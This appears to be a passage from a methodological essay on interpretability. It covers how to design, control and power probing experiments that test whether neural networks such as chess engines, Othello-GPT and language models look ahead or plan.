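Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that effort by treating probing as data transmission. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can shorten the message by using a probe that predicts the labels, but the bits needed to convey the probe also count.

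In their online code, Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed. She and the receiver train the same probe on those labels, she uses it to compress the next batch, both retrain, and so on. A label to which the probe assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send.

Suppose there are 1,000 left-or-right labels, and two probes both end up giving 99% probability to the correct label. One probe reads an activation that holds the turn in a simple form, so it needs only 10 examples to learn it. Those 10 labels take 10 bits to encode and the other 990 take 0.0145 bits each, for a total of about 24 bits. The other probe has to learn to solve the maze, which takes 500 examples, so its total is about 507 bits, roughly twenty times as many for the same final accuracy.

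Voita and Titov also used a variational code, whose length explicitly includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. They repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, accuracy was 96.3% for the random tags and 93.7% for the real ones, but the code took 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

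Description length also separates trained from untrained networks better than accuracy does, though not perfectly. On part-of-speech tagging, the first layer of ELMo scored 97.8% and a randomly initialised version scored 95.7%, while their codes were 209 and 273 kilobits long. Voita and Titov write that the codes were longer for the random network, but their results contain an exception. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random network's (54.3), although the online code was shorter for ELMo.

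### When the target is a future move

All these tests were designed for grammar, and they work less well against a probe that searches. The chess-engine probe would pass a simple control task perfectly, because the task only detects memorisation. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a random tag for each, but positions in a set of chess puzzles rarely recur. If every position gets a random "best move", no probe can predict the labels of new positions, so the engine probe's selectivity will be as high as possible even though it computes the answer itself.

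A control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer when copied into another run. Early states led to the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

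The chess equivalent would be to shuffle the third moves among puzzles whose first move lands on the same square, which would expose a probe that had only learned common follow-ups. A researcher could detect a probe that searches by labeling the same positions with the best line in a variant where each player tries to lose all their pieces. Training would not have taught the network to compute those lines, so if the probe learns them about as easily as the best lines in ordinary chess, it is probably doing the search itself.

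Description length reveals when a probe has to learn chess from the labels, because that takes far more examples than reading off a stored move. It doesn't reveal a chess engine that the researcher built into the probe, because Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design in advance, so the design adds nothing to the description length.

The comparison with a random network can also be misleading. Both networks contain the position, but training may have put it in a form the probe can easily use, while random layers scramble it. A probe that can do a little searching could then succeed on the trained network and fail on the random one, where it would have to unscramble the board before searching. The gap would show only that the current position is easier to read from the trained network, not that the trained network looks ahead.

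Li and colleagues' probes on Othello-GPT had a hidden layer and probably computed the current disc colours themselves, even though they did far better on the trained network than on a randomly initialised one.

A comparison with the raw input does catch the chess engine if the input is an explicit board, as in Leela or Sokoban, because the engine does just as well there. For Othello-GPT, whose input is a list of moves, or for a language model given a game in text, the probe on the raw input would first have to reconstruct the board. The comparison would then be unfair in the same way as the one with the random network. A fairer test gives both probes the present position, b, in the most readable form available and asks what the activation adds:

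I_Q(h → V | b) = H_Q(V | b) − H_Q(V | b, h).

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes this quantity, the information about one variable that is usable beyond another, in general terms. It gives a probe no credit for what can be worked out from the board alone, but it can also produce a null for a network that does look ahead. If an engine finds the right line from the board 99% of the time, Leela's activations can add almost nothing, however deeply Leela has searched.

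### Too weak and too strong

A weak probe can give a false null, because the variable may be present in a form it can't read, and a strong probe can give a false positive, because it may compute the variable from something else. These risks overlap, so no level of strength avoids both. For example, probes with one hidden layer were strong enough in Othello-GPT that they probably computed the colours themselves, but they were too weak to recover more than a few percent of the sequences from the smallest recurrent networks that store sequences by magnitude.

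Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the best-performing probe whatever its size, since it gives the tightest estimate of the information in the activations. They call the choice between "the network encodes the property" and "the probe has learned the task" a false dichotomy. This is right if the aim is to estimate mutual information, but then, by their own theorem, the answer is known before the experiment. They accept that simple probes may reveal whether information is structured so that later parts of a network can easily use it, which is what someone studying lookahead needs to know. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

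Many recent papers report results from several probes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses linear probes for its main results on how language models represent an opponent in a game, because stronger probes might learn the target function themselves. It also reports a probe with two hidden layers and a description length. To argue that the probe doesn't cause a drop in probe accuracy, it points out that accuracy drops similarly when the model is asked directly. The model's answer comes from its whole non-linear computation, so it serves as a decoder that needs no extra training. For plans, this check works only if the model can and does report them.

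The choice of probe should depend on the claim. If a linear probe finds a future move, that is good evidence that the model represents it, because the probe has little capacity to compute the move itself. If a linear probe fails, a stronger probe is a better test, and its failure is stronger evidence if it had enough training data. If the stronger probe succeeds, it could be unclear whether the model or the probe computed the move.

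### Probes built from evidence about the network

One way to limit both risks is to keep the probe small but give it a structure that other evidence about the network suggests. The bilinear chess probe copied the form of an attention head, the square-by-square Sokoban probes matched the layout of the network's memory, and the onion probe was modelled on the behaviour of the gates. Each could decode something that a generic linear probe would probably miss, but had little capacity to compute the answer itself.

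Restricting a probe's form does not by itself guarantee that the probe is too weak to compute the answer. Hewitt and Liang also tested a bilinear probe, which predicted the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. It scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on a control task that randomly assigned each word to always point to itself, the first word or the last word. Their text gives the probe's selectivity, the difference between these scores, as 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout. The correct figure is 6.6. The bilinear probe's weight matrix had a rank of up to 1,000, while the chess probe reduced each activation to 32 numbers.

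A better reason to trust the chess probe is its size. The weaker chess network that Jenner and colleagues used to filter the puzzles has about eight times as many parameters as the probe, and it gave the right third move a probability of at most 10%. The probe is therefore very unlikely to have learned to solve these puzzles from the position alone. But its input came from Leela's twelfth layer, so it might still have completed the last step of a calculation that Leela had mostly done.

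Fitting the probe's structure to the network after seeing earlier results could explain a tiny advantage over the baseline, because a researcher who tries enough designs will eventually find one that works, but it could not explain an accuracy of 92% on puzzles the probe had never seen. If the researcher tries 1,000 designs and reports the best, specifying that design adds only about 10 bits to the description length. Naming one of 64 squares takes 6 bits, so the labels for the roughly 15,750 puzzles on which Jenner and colleagues trained take up to 94,500 bits.

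Trying many probe designs can lead a researcher to one that computes the answer itself. Such a probe would also do so on new puzzles, so testing on fresh data would not expose it. Tests for whether a probe computes the answer therefore matter more when the researcher settled on its structure late. It also helps if the structure came from evidence other than probe scores, as it did for the chess probe.

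This intermediate approach supports positive results much better than null results. A network that doesn't look ahead has no such attention head or gate to copy, and a researcher who finds none can't tell whether the network doesn't look ahead or does so in an unfamiliar way. The researcher can borrow a structure from another network, for instance by applying the bilinear probe to a new chess engine, but a failure would show only that the new network doesn't store future moves as Leela does. Even in Leela, Cruz found types of puzzle in which no single head responded strongly to patching.

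### What interventions can settle

Researchers usually answer doubts about strong probes by editing what the probe found and checking whether the network's output changes to match. If a researcher changes the supposed plan and the network follows the new one, the plan can't exist only in the probe. For this reason, Nanda considers Li and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT much more compelling than their probe scores.

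Those edits worked even though the network didn't use the probe's categories, because changing an activation until the probe's output switches to another colour also changes who owns the disc. A chess-engine probe could mislead in the same way. Adjusting an activation until the engine's best line changes will usually also change the position that the activation encodes, and even a network that only lists legal moves will then list different ones. The researcher therefore needs to predict an effect that changing the plan would have but changing the position would not.

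Sutter and colleagues showed that the problem of probe strength returns in full when researchers allow complicated edits. They studied a standard test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and passes an activation from each run through a reversible map. The researcher then copies the part that supposedly holds one variable from one mapped activation to the other, reverses the map, and lets the network finish. The test succeeds if the output is what the algorithm would produce after the same swap. Researchers train the map to make the test succeed, usually requiring it to be linear.

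Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the task. They then tried different maps on Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order in which the names appear. A complicated non-linear map passed the test almost perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. A flexible map can presumably learn to write whatever activation makes the later layers produce the right name.

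Their theorem proves only that such maps exist, not that a researcher could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In the experiments, though, the maps worked on held-out sentences. An intervention is therefore convincing only if the edit is simple, like the single direction that Nanda and colleagues added to Othello-GPT's activations to change the owner of a disc.

Interventions help much less with a null result. If the probe failed, its weights don't point to the variable, so editing activations along them will do nothing useful whether or not the network has a plan. Activation patching needs no probe, so the variable's format doesn't matter. But the researcher still has to choose which activations to copy, and a poor choice can produce another null, as it did for single attention heads in Gemma-3-27B.

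## Statistical power and positive controls

A null result counts against lookahead only if the experiment would probably have detected lookahead that was there (premise 2 of the argument). Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) follows the convention that an experiment with less than 80% power is underpowered. If 65% of people prefer one of two chatbots, a sample of 100 will show a significant difference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time.

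Card and colleagues estimated that three widely used language benchmarks had test sets too small to reliably detect the improvements that papers typically claimed on them. *NLPStatTest* (2020) notes that NLP researchers rarely calculate power, although it is standard practice in psychology and clinical trials. A probe's effect size is its margin over the baseline, which depends on how often the network looks ahead in the positions tested.

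### When the network rarely looks ahead

Suppose a probe for a future move scores 30% where the network does not look ahead, which is also the baseline, and 90% where it does. If the network looks ahead in 5% of positions, the probe's average score is

0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 90% = 33%.

With 1,000 test positions and a 30% baseline, the standard error (the typical random error in the score) is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, the probe must score above 32.8%, which is 1.96 standard errors above the baseline. A probe whose true average is 33% does so only 54% of the time. Raising this power to 80% takes about 1,900 positions. If the network looks ahead in only 1% of positions, the test needs about 46,000, because the required number grows with the inverse square of that fraction.

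Sweeping over layers lowers the power further. A researcher who tests 15 layers and wants to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% has to use a stricter threshold at each one. The standard correction divides the 5% by 15, which lowers the power at a layer that holds the plan from 54% to 20%.

The calculation also assumes that positions are independent, but positions from the same game or text are not. Ma and Rui's 21,000 test tokens came from at most 200 passages, an average of at least 105 tokens per passage. With 105 tokens per passage and a correlation of 0.05 between the probe's successes within a passage, the variance of the score would be 1 + 104 × 0.05 = 6.2 times as large, and their margin of error would increase from half a point to about 1.2 points.

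If the baseline is a second probe's score, that score also has sampling error. The standard test for two classifiers on the same examples, McNemar's test, uses only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. Card and colleagues show that the test has more power when the classifiers agree more often. In the example above, 80% power requires about 870 positions if exactly one of the two probes is right on 10% of them, and about 3,500 if that share is 40%.

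Finding positions where the network looks ahead raises statistical power far more than adding positions at random. Ten such positions would be enough to distinguish a probe that is 90% accurate from one that is 30% accurate. The first gets at least six of ten right 99.8% of the time, and the second does so less than 5% of the time. Jenner and colleagues' puzzle filter selected for such positions.

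The researcher has to choose the effect size for a power calculation before seeing the result. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed effect. This is especially misleading for a null result, because an effect too small to be significant will always give a calculated power below about one half, however good the experiment was. Estimates from pilot data can be almost as unreliable. *On the data requirements of probing* used pilot studies of different sizes to recommend how many training examples a comparison of two language models needed, and the recommendations ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million.

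### Training on mostly irrelevant examples

The 90% figure assumes that the probe has learned to decode the plan. If its training positions are also a random sample, 95% of them don't contain the plan, which makes decoding harder to learn.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, work out the effect of such dilution for probes that detect social bias in language models. In their model, only a fraction α of sentences mention a demographic group. The activations for these sentences form two clouds, one per class, whose centres are s standard deviations apart. The activations for all other sentences lie midway between the clouds, whatever their label. The best possible AUC, which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, is then

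α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The terms cover pairs in which both, one or neither of the examples carries the signal. Replacing "mentions a group" with "the network looks ahead here" gives a law for lookahead. At α = 0.05, even perfectly separated clouds give an AUC of only 0.549. More flexible probes can't do better, because the irrelevant activations contain nothing about the label.

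Hai and Li describe an auditor whose probe has an AUC of 1.0 on sentences that all mention gender. On a corpus where only about three in ten sentences mention gender, the same probe on the same model gets 0.70. On a hundred sentences with even fewer mentions it gets 0.55, which is less than one standard error above chance. They argue that the auditor should report this last result as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

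They also give a formula for the smallest fraction α of positions with lookahead that n test examples can detect, which is about 2.05 × 2.49/(s√n) for 80% power and a one-sided 5% test. With 1,000 test examples and s = 8, the low end of what they measured in language models, the formula gives 2%. But it treats AUC as proportional to s, which is only accurate when s is small. The full law gives about 4.7%, so 1,000 examples would barely detect lookahead in 5% of positions.

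Dilution costs even more in training. Consider a simple linear probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The irrelevant examples pull both averages towards the middle, which shrinks the true difference by a factor of α but leaves the noise as large as before. If the noise is equal in all d directions, the squared ratio of signal to noise in the weights is

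α² s² n / (4d),

where n is the number of training examples. For activations of 768 numbers and s = 2, this ratio reaches 1 with 768 examples if all are relevant, but takes 307,200 if only 5% are. A researcher who could recognise the relevant positions would need to collect only 15,360 positions to find 768 of them.

The formula also shows why n has to be large relative to d. A linear probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can fit almost any two-class labels on up to 4,097 examples, including random ones, so a perfect training score on that few examples is not evidence that the activations encode the labels. *On the data requirements of probing* calculates that 40,000 examples bring a linear probe of this size within 0.05 of the best achievable score. It mistakenly counts 2³² × (d + 1) possible probes. Each of the d + 1 weights can take 2³² values independently, so the correct count is 2³²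 raised to the power d + 1, and the formula then gives about 73 million examples. That is far more than probes usually need, because the formula covers the worst case. It is more useful to train the probe on growing subsets of the data and check whether its score is still rising at the full size, in which case the null result is premature.

Probes can do well with little data when the signal is strong. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than using equal numbers of each, raised the AUC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positive examples, this benefit almost disappeared. These results are encouraging for detecting plans that occur rarely, but Tyagi and Heimersheim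 knew which examples were positive, and they acknowledge that spam is a simple concept for a language model. A probe for the move two turns ahead has a label at every position, but the labels don't show where the network looked ahead.

### Rare labels and the choice of score

Labels can be rare even if the network looks ahead everywhere. Suppose a probe has to predict whether a chess network will sacrifice a piece within three moves, and the answer is yes in 5% of positions. Some feature of the activation is active in 60% of the "yes" positions and 5% of the "no" positions. When it is active, the probability of a sacrifice is

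0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0475) = 39%.

When the feature is present, a sacrifice is nearly eight times as likely as usual, but its probability is still below one half, so the most accurate probe always answers "no". That probe scores 95%, the same as the baseline, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report a null. Yet the feature removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about the sacrifice (0.073 of 0.286 bits), and a probe that used it would have an AUC of 0.775.

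F1 avoids this problem, but it depends on how common the label is. Here, a probe that answers "yes" whenever the feature is active has an F1 of 0.47. The same feature would give 0.73 if half of all positions had the label "yes". F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across variables, such as the two kinds of fact in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, where the robot arm was empty about half the time but a given block rarely lay on a particular other block.

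The balance of the labels does not change AUC, but it affects how precisely AUC can be estimated. With 1,000 test examples, the formula that Hai and Li use gives a standard error under the null hypothesis of 0.018 if half the examples are positive and 0.042 if only 50 are. Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore had good reason to test on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, even though they trained on very unequal numbers.

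### How much a null should change one's mind

Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the network represents the variable. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability of absence after a null is

0.95(1 − p) / (0.95(1 − p) + p(1 − power)).

| Power | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | 58% | 13% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 35% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 68% |

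If a representation is equally likely to be present or absent beforehand, a null from a test with 80% power raises the probability of absence from 50% to 83%. A null at 30% power raises it only to 58%, which is hardly enough to justify the experiment. In Othello-GPT, the network's nearly perfect legal play was already strong evidence that it tracked the board. Someone 90% sure of that should still have thought a representation more likely than not after a well-powered test found nothing, and should have started to doubt the probe's labels.

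The power in this formula has to account for everything that could make the probe miss the variable, including the wrong frame or format. Suppose a test has 80% power if the network stores the variable linearly in the researcher's terms, and the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network representing the variable would store it that way. If it stores the variable another way, the probe beats the baseline only by chance, 5% of the time. The overall power is then 42.5%, and a null result raises the probability that the variable is absent from 50% to 62%, rather than to the 83% that 80% power would give.

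Repeating the experiment helps much less when the probes share an untested assumption. Two independent nulls at 80% power would raise the probability of absence from 50% to 96%. If both probes depend on the same assumption, and it has a 50% chance of being true, two nulls raise the probability only to 66%, and further nulls of this kind can never raise it above two thirds. A control or probe that tests the shared assumption is more useful than another probe at another layer.

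### Controls in the same activations

The 90% in the first example was an assumption. In practice, such a figure has to come from a positive control, in which the researcher runs the same procedure on a case where the variable is known to be present and checks whether the procedure detects it.

The easiest positive control is to probe the same activations for another variable. Someone probing a chess network for its third move could also probe for the piece on each square. If the second probe works, the researcher has stored the right activations, matched them to the right inputs and trained the probe properly.

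A successful positive control is weak evidence about a variable in another frame or format. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones almost perfectly. If Li and colleagues had used that as a positive control, it would have succeeded, and their null for disc colour would have looked more convincing. But "empty" means the same thing in the colour frame and the relative frame, so the control could not detect that they had chosen the wrong frame. In the toy onion model, a control that predicts the first token would be just as misleading. A good control resembles the target in as many respects as possible, including the number of classes, the rarity of the labels and the dependence on whose turn it is.

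*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report interventions on their own activations. A model that reports nothing might be unable to report the intervention, or the intervention might have left no trace, so the study trains a linear probe at each intervention site and excludes sites where the probe does no better than chance. On one seven-billion-parameter model, the probe was right 95.8% of the time, against 50% by chance. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the margin over chance was 12.5 points, so this check could not reliably distinguish a true margin of ten points from none.

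### Networks with a known search algorithm

A more demanding control is a network already known to look ahead. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out how a small transformer finds paths in trees. Its input lists the edges of a 16-node tree in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and it has to write the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of new ones. It writes no intermediate reasoning, so it has to search within a single pass to choose the first step.

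The network searches backwards from the goal. In the first layer, attention copies the first node of each edge onto the token for the second and copies the goal onto the last token of the input. Each later layer finds the edge that ends at the node the search has reached and copies that edge's starting node to the last token, which moves the search one step closer to the root. With six layers, the network can climb five edges this way. For longer paths, it builds pieces of the path in parallel on tokens it no longer needs, then joins them. The last two layers also check which children of the current node are dead ends and favour the others.

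To test the account of the backward search, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each attention head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. The network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. Their linear probe results depended heavily on where they probed.

| Variable | Where the probe read it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
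| Both nodes of an edge | Token of the first node, after layer 1 | 0.19 |
| Both nodes of an edge | Token of the second node, after layer 1 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Last token, before layer 1 | 0.03 |
| The goal | Last token, after layer 1 | 1.00 |
| A piece of the path | Working-memory tokens, after layer 4 | 0.93 |
| Children of the current node | Last token, after layer 4 | 0.00 |
| Children of the current node | Last token, after layer 5 | 0.48 |
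| Children of the current node | Last token, after layer 6 | 0.98 |

The low scores are correct for the locations probed. For example, the representation at the first node's token cannot encode the second node, because this kind of transformer cannot see later tokens. The scores are misleading only if taken to describe the whole network.

Brinkmann and colleagues labeled the pieces of path in working memory by using the attention weights to determine which nodes each token had collected, because the output would not show the pieces that the network never used.

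A researcher could also use this network to check whether the coordinate frame of a planned set of labels would let a probe detect a search that runs backwards. Suppose the path is 1, 4, 9, 12, with 12 as the goal. Layer 2 writes node 9, which is one step above the goal, and layer 3 writes node 4. For the path 1, 4, 6, 9, 12, layer 2 again writes 9 and layer 3 writes 6. Layer 2 therefore writes the node two steps from the root in the first path, but layer 3 writes it in the second. A probe for "the node two steps from now" would have to use the path length to select the right layer's node, while a probe for "the node one step above the goal" would not. A linear probe would therefore probably do much worse with the first label, though Brinkmann and colleagues did not compare the two.

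*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in one-layer transformers, which write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. Such a network could serve as a matching negative control. It solves the task, but with one layer it probably can't follow several edges toward the root before writing anything, so a probe that finds the whole path in its activations at the start is probably doing the search itself.

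Compiled transformers offer more certainty about what a network computes. Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, so the computation is known. Lindner and colleagues suggest using such networks to test classifier probes and other methods. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their weights. However, Tracr gives every variable its own set of directions at right angles to all the others. A linear probe should therefore read any of them easily, and its success would not show whether it could read the formats that trained networks might use. Lindner and colleagues can compress the variables into fewer dimensions so that they overlap, but the compression is itself linear. Their examples include counting, sorting and checking parentheses, so a researcher who wanted a control for lookahead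 would first have to write a program that searches.

Success on any of these networks shows that the procedure can detect at least one kind of lookahead, but not that a chess network or a language model looks ahead in the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues also caution that language models may not solve the task by similar mechanisms.

### Planted signals

Planting a known signal in the data shows how strong a variable must be for a procedure to detect it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used this method to check a null result about networks during training. Certain descriptors of a network had not improved predictions of its response beyond what conventional measurements achieved. The study then added a known signal to the descriptors at increasing strengths and repeated the test. Detection became reliable at a strength of 0.710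 on the study's scale, while the descriptors' own value was 0.092. The test could therefore have missed a real signal several times stronger than the one observed, and the study makes no claims about signals below its detection limit.

A researcher could measure the power of a probing experiment by planting a signal in the activations. They would give every position a random label, assign each label a random direction, and add a small multiple of that direction to the activation in 5% of positions. Then they would train and test the probe exactly as before, raising the multiple until the probe beat its baseline in 80% of repetitions. This measures the combined effect of dilution, limited training data and correlated positions without a formula. Random labels also keep the planted signal separate from any real plan.

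*On the data requirements of probing* damaged a known signal by adding random noise to word vectors that carry information about tense. At 80% power, 1,024 test examples were enough to detect the damage when the noise variance was 0.1, but up to 16,384 were needed when it was 0.03.

The detection limit applies only to the format in which the researcher planted the label. If the researcher planted it as the product of two directions, which is how Othello-GPT represents disc colour, a linear probe would miss it at any strength. Planting the same label in several formats would show which of them the procedure can detect.

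### A relearned decoder

The last kind of control trains a copy of the network's own reading mechanism on its frozen activations, as Csordás and colleagues did for their recurrent networks. Their control networks showed that the linear methods could work. The new decoder's success showed that the information was present and that there was enough data for a decoder to learn to extract it.

The method suits a memory task better than lookahead. In the memory task, the networks output the stored sequence token by token, so the decoder could be modeled on the layers that do this. A chess network outputs only its next move. A copy of its last layers would learn to predict that move, but no part of the network is trained to output the third move, so a decoder for the third move has nothing to copy. A more general decoder could be trained to predict it, but that decoder might work out the move itself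 instead of reading it from the network's activations.

### Stating a null as a bound

A null result is more useful when the researcher reports the largest effect consistent with the data. Suppose the probe in the first example scores 30.5% on 1,000 positions, against a baseline of 30%. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 30.5 + 1.645 × 1.46, or 32.9%, so the data rule out a margin of more than about 2.9 points.

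That margin is the product of two unknowns, the fraction f of positions where the network looks ahead and the gain g in the probe's score at those positions:

f × g ≤ 2.9 points.

Let g be the number of points the probe gains at positions where the network has a plan. If g is 60, the network looks ahead in at most 4.8% of positions. If g is only 20, the bound is 14.5%. The null result is consistent with both frequent plans that the probe reads badly and rare plans that it reads well, so the researcher needs a positive control to estimate g.

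The same reasoning applies to Ma and Rui's null for the token eight places ahead. With a margin of error of half a point, f × g is at most about half a point. This rules out a readable plan with a gain of 60 points at more than 0.8% of tokens, but not one with a gain of 5 points at 10% of tokens. If the tokens within a passage are correlated, as in the example above, both limits more than double.

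In an equivalence test, the researcher names in advance the smallest margin over the baseline that would matter, and claims a null only if the upper limit on the probe's margin falls below it. This takes more data than failing to find a significant difference. If the probe's true margin is zero and the baseline accuracy is 30%, an 80% chance of ruling out a margin of three points requires about 1,400 positions, and ruling out one point requires about 13,000. A researcher who hopes for a null can get one from the usual significance test by collecting too little data, but in an equivalence test too little data leaves the upper limit too high to support the claim.

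## Whether lookahead needs a readable future state, and whether a readable one is used

Suppose an experiment had enough power to detect a future state in any format, anywhere in the network and under any description, and it found none. Concluding that the network does no lookahead would still require a fifth premise, that a network that looks ahead must represent future states somewhere.

The reason to believe that lookahead needs a readable future state is that a network has to compute consequences from something. A chess move is good or bad because of the positions it leads to, so a network that judges moves by their consequences must at some stage hold numbers that depend on those positions. The case is stronger for longer horizons. In a maze with two options at every step, there are 1,024 routes of ten steps, and many of them pass through the same squares. Evaluating each square once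 and reusing the result takes less computation than scoring every route separately, and a result that later layers reuse has to appear in the activations.

However, a number can depend on a future state without representing that state, and this can happen even in a very small maze.

### A two-step maze

A robot faces two doors, left and right. Each leads to a room with two more doors, numbered 1 and 2, with a reward behind each. The rewards are 2 and 9 in the left room and 5 and 6 in the right room. The robot has to collect the largest reward it can.

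One kind of network steps through the rooms one at a time. It sets part of its activation to "in the left room", finds the rewards there and keeps the larger one, 9. It then does the same for the right room, gets 6, and chooses left. A probe for the imagined room would succeed if the researcher applied it while the activation represented that room.

Another kind of network stores a value for each option. If the rewards never changed during training, it needs only two learned numbers, 9 for left and 6 for right, and it picks the larger. Its activations don't represent either room. Both networks go left, so their behaviour in this maze doesn't distinguish them. But if the reward of 9 drops to 1, the network that steps through the rooms values the left room at 2 and goes right, while the network with stored values still goes left.

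It is hard to call the stored values lookahead. What lies behind the doors affected the choice only through training, which moved each stored value towards the rewards that followed. Nothing the network computes when it chooses depends on the second pair of doors. Bush and colleagues draw a similar distinction, noting that reinforcement-learning researchers use "planning" both for algorithms that use a model of the environment during training and for planning at the moment of decision. If stored values are not lookahead, they are not a counterexample to premise 5, and a null result on such a network is correct.

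A third network causes more trouble. Suppose the rewards vary, and the network reads them from a sign at the start as a₁ and a₂ for the left room and b₁ and b₂ for the right. The larger of two numbers is

max(a₁, a₂) = (a₁ + a₂ + |a₁ − a₂|) / 2,

and a single layer with four ReLU units can compute |a₁ − a₂| and |b₁ − b₂|. With the original rewards, the left room is worth (11 + 7)/2 = 9 and the right room (11 + 1)/2 = 6, so the robot goes left. If the 9 becomes a 1, the values are 2 and 6 and it goes right. This network responds to the consequences of the second move, but it never represents being in a room.

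Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe to predict the second move, labelled by the number of the door that the robot will take. The activation contains the four rewards and the two absolute differences. Swapping the door numbers in both rooms reverses the label but leaves the absolute differences unchanged, so they can't help a linear probe. The best linear probe checks whether a₁ + b₁ is greater than a₂ + b₂, which is right five times in six if the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed over the same range. A linear probe on the raw sign is just as accurate. A probe with a hidden layer could do better, but it could reach the same accuracy from the sign. The researcher would record a null result even though the network compares the best outcomes two moves ahead.

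A defender of premise 5 could reply that the values 9 and 6 are representations of the future, because they give the reward the robot can expect. That use of the word is reasonable, but it makes premise 3 much harder to satisfy. If any quantity that depends on the future counts as a future state, a researcher who probed only for moves and positions has covered a small part of the possibilities.

### Definitions of planning that disagree

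Whether these networks plan also depends on the definition of planning. Bush and colleagues say that in earlier reinforcement-learning work, an agent plans if it uses an explicit model of its environment to select the actions with the best predicted long-term consequences. Their example is MuZero, a game-playing agent that searches through such a model. A network without a built-in model can't meet this definition, whatever it computes internally. Bush and colleagues' own test doesn't require an explicit model. It requires that the agent form, evaluate and act on plans, which are sequences of possible future actions, and the agent may predict a plan's consequences in any way.

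Under the criteria of Nainani and colleagues, a model plans when it encodes a later token early and that encoding shapes the tokens before it. No evaluation is required. A plan for the token directly after the next one cannot qualify, because no token lies between the two. The definition is relevant to performance, since the base version of Gemma-2-2B reliably solved the programming cases that involved only improvisation but did worse on those that involved planning.

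The table applies four definitions to the three maze networks and to a language model that selects a rhyme word early and writes towards it without evaluating alternatives.

| Definition of planning or lookahead | Steps through rooms | Computes values from the sign | Stored values | Rhyme fixed early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects actions with an explicit world model | Only if its designers built the model in | No | No | No |
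| Bush and colleagues | Yes | Unclear, since it predicts rewards but forms no sequence of actions | No | No |
| Nainani and colleagues | Only on routes of three or more moves | No | No | Yes |
| Future consequences help to decide the present output | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Premise 5 is safest under the definition that Nainani and colleagues use, because that definition requires an encoding of the future token. Under the broadest definition, the network that computes values from the sign is a counterexample. A researcher can therefore make the premise true by choosing a narrow definition, but the conclusion then rules out less.

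### Plans built backwards or inside one layer

A network can also work backwards from a goal, like the maze network that follows stored distances to the exit and never represents where the robot will be later. The Sokoban network extends part of its plan back from a target, but a linear probe can still read that plan. While the network is building the plan, a probe may find the final pushes before it finds the next ones, so a null result at a short horizon doesn't imply one at a longer horizon.

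A future state may also exist too briefly for a probe to detect. Researchers usually store activations after each layer, so they miss anything a layer computes and uses only internally. In the maze, one unit responds only when door 1 is better than door 2 in the left room, and another only when door 2 is better, but the layer outputs only their sum. Probing the units themselves could reveal which door is better.

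How much can a network fit into one layer? Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task that bears on this. At each position n, a two-layer transformer reads a random number x(n) and a random bit. If the bit is 0, it has to output x(n). If the bit is 1, it has to output

sin(10x(n−1)) + sin(10x(n−2)) + … + sin(10x(n−10)).

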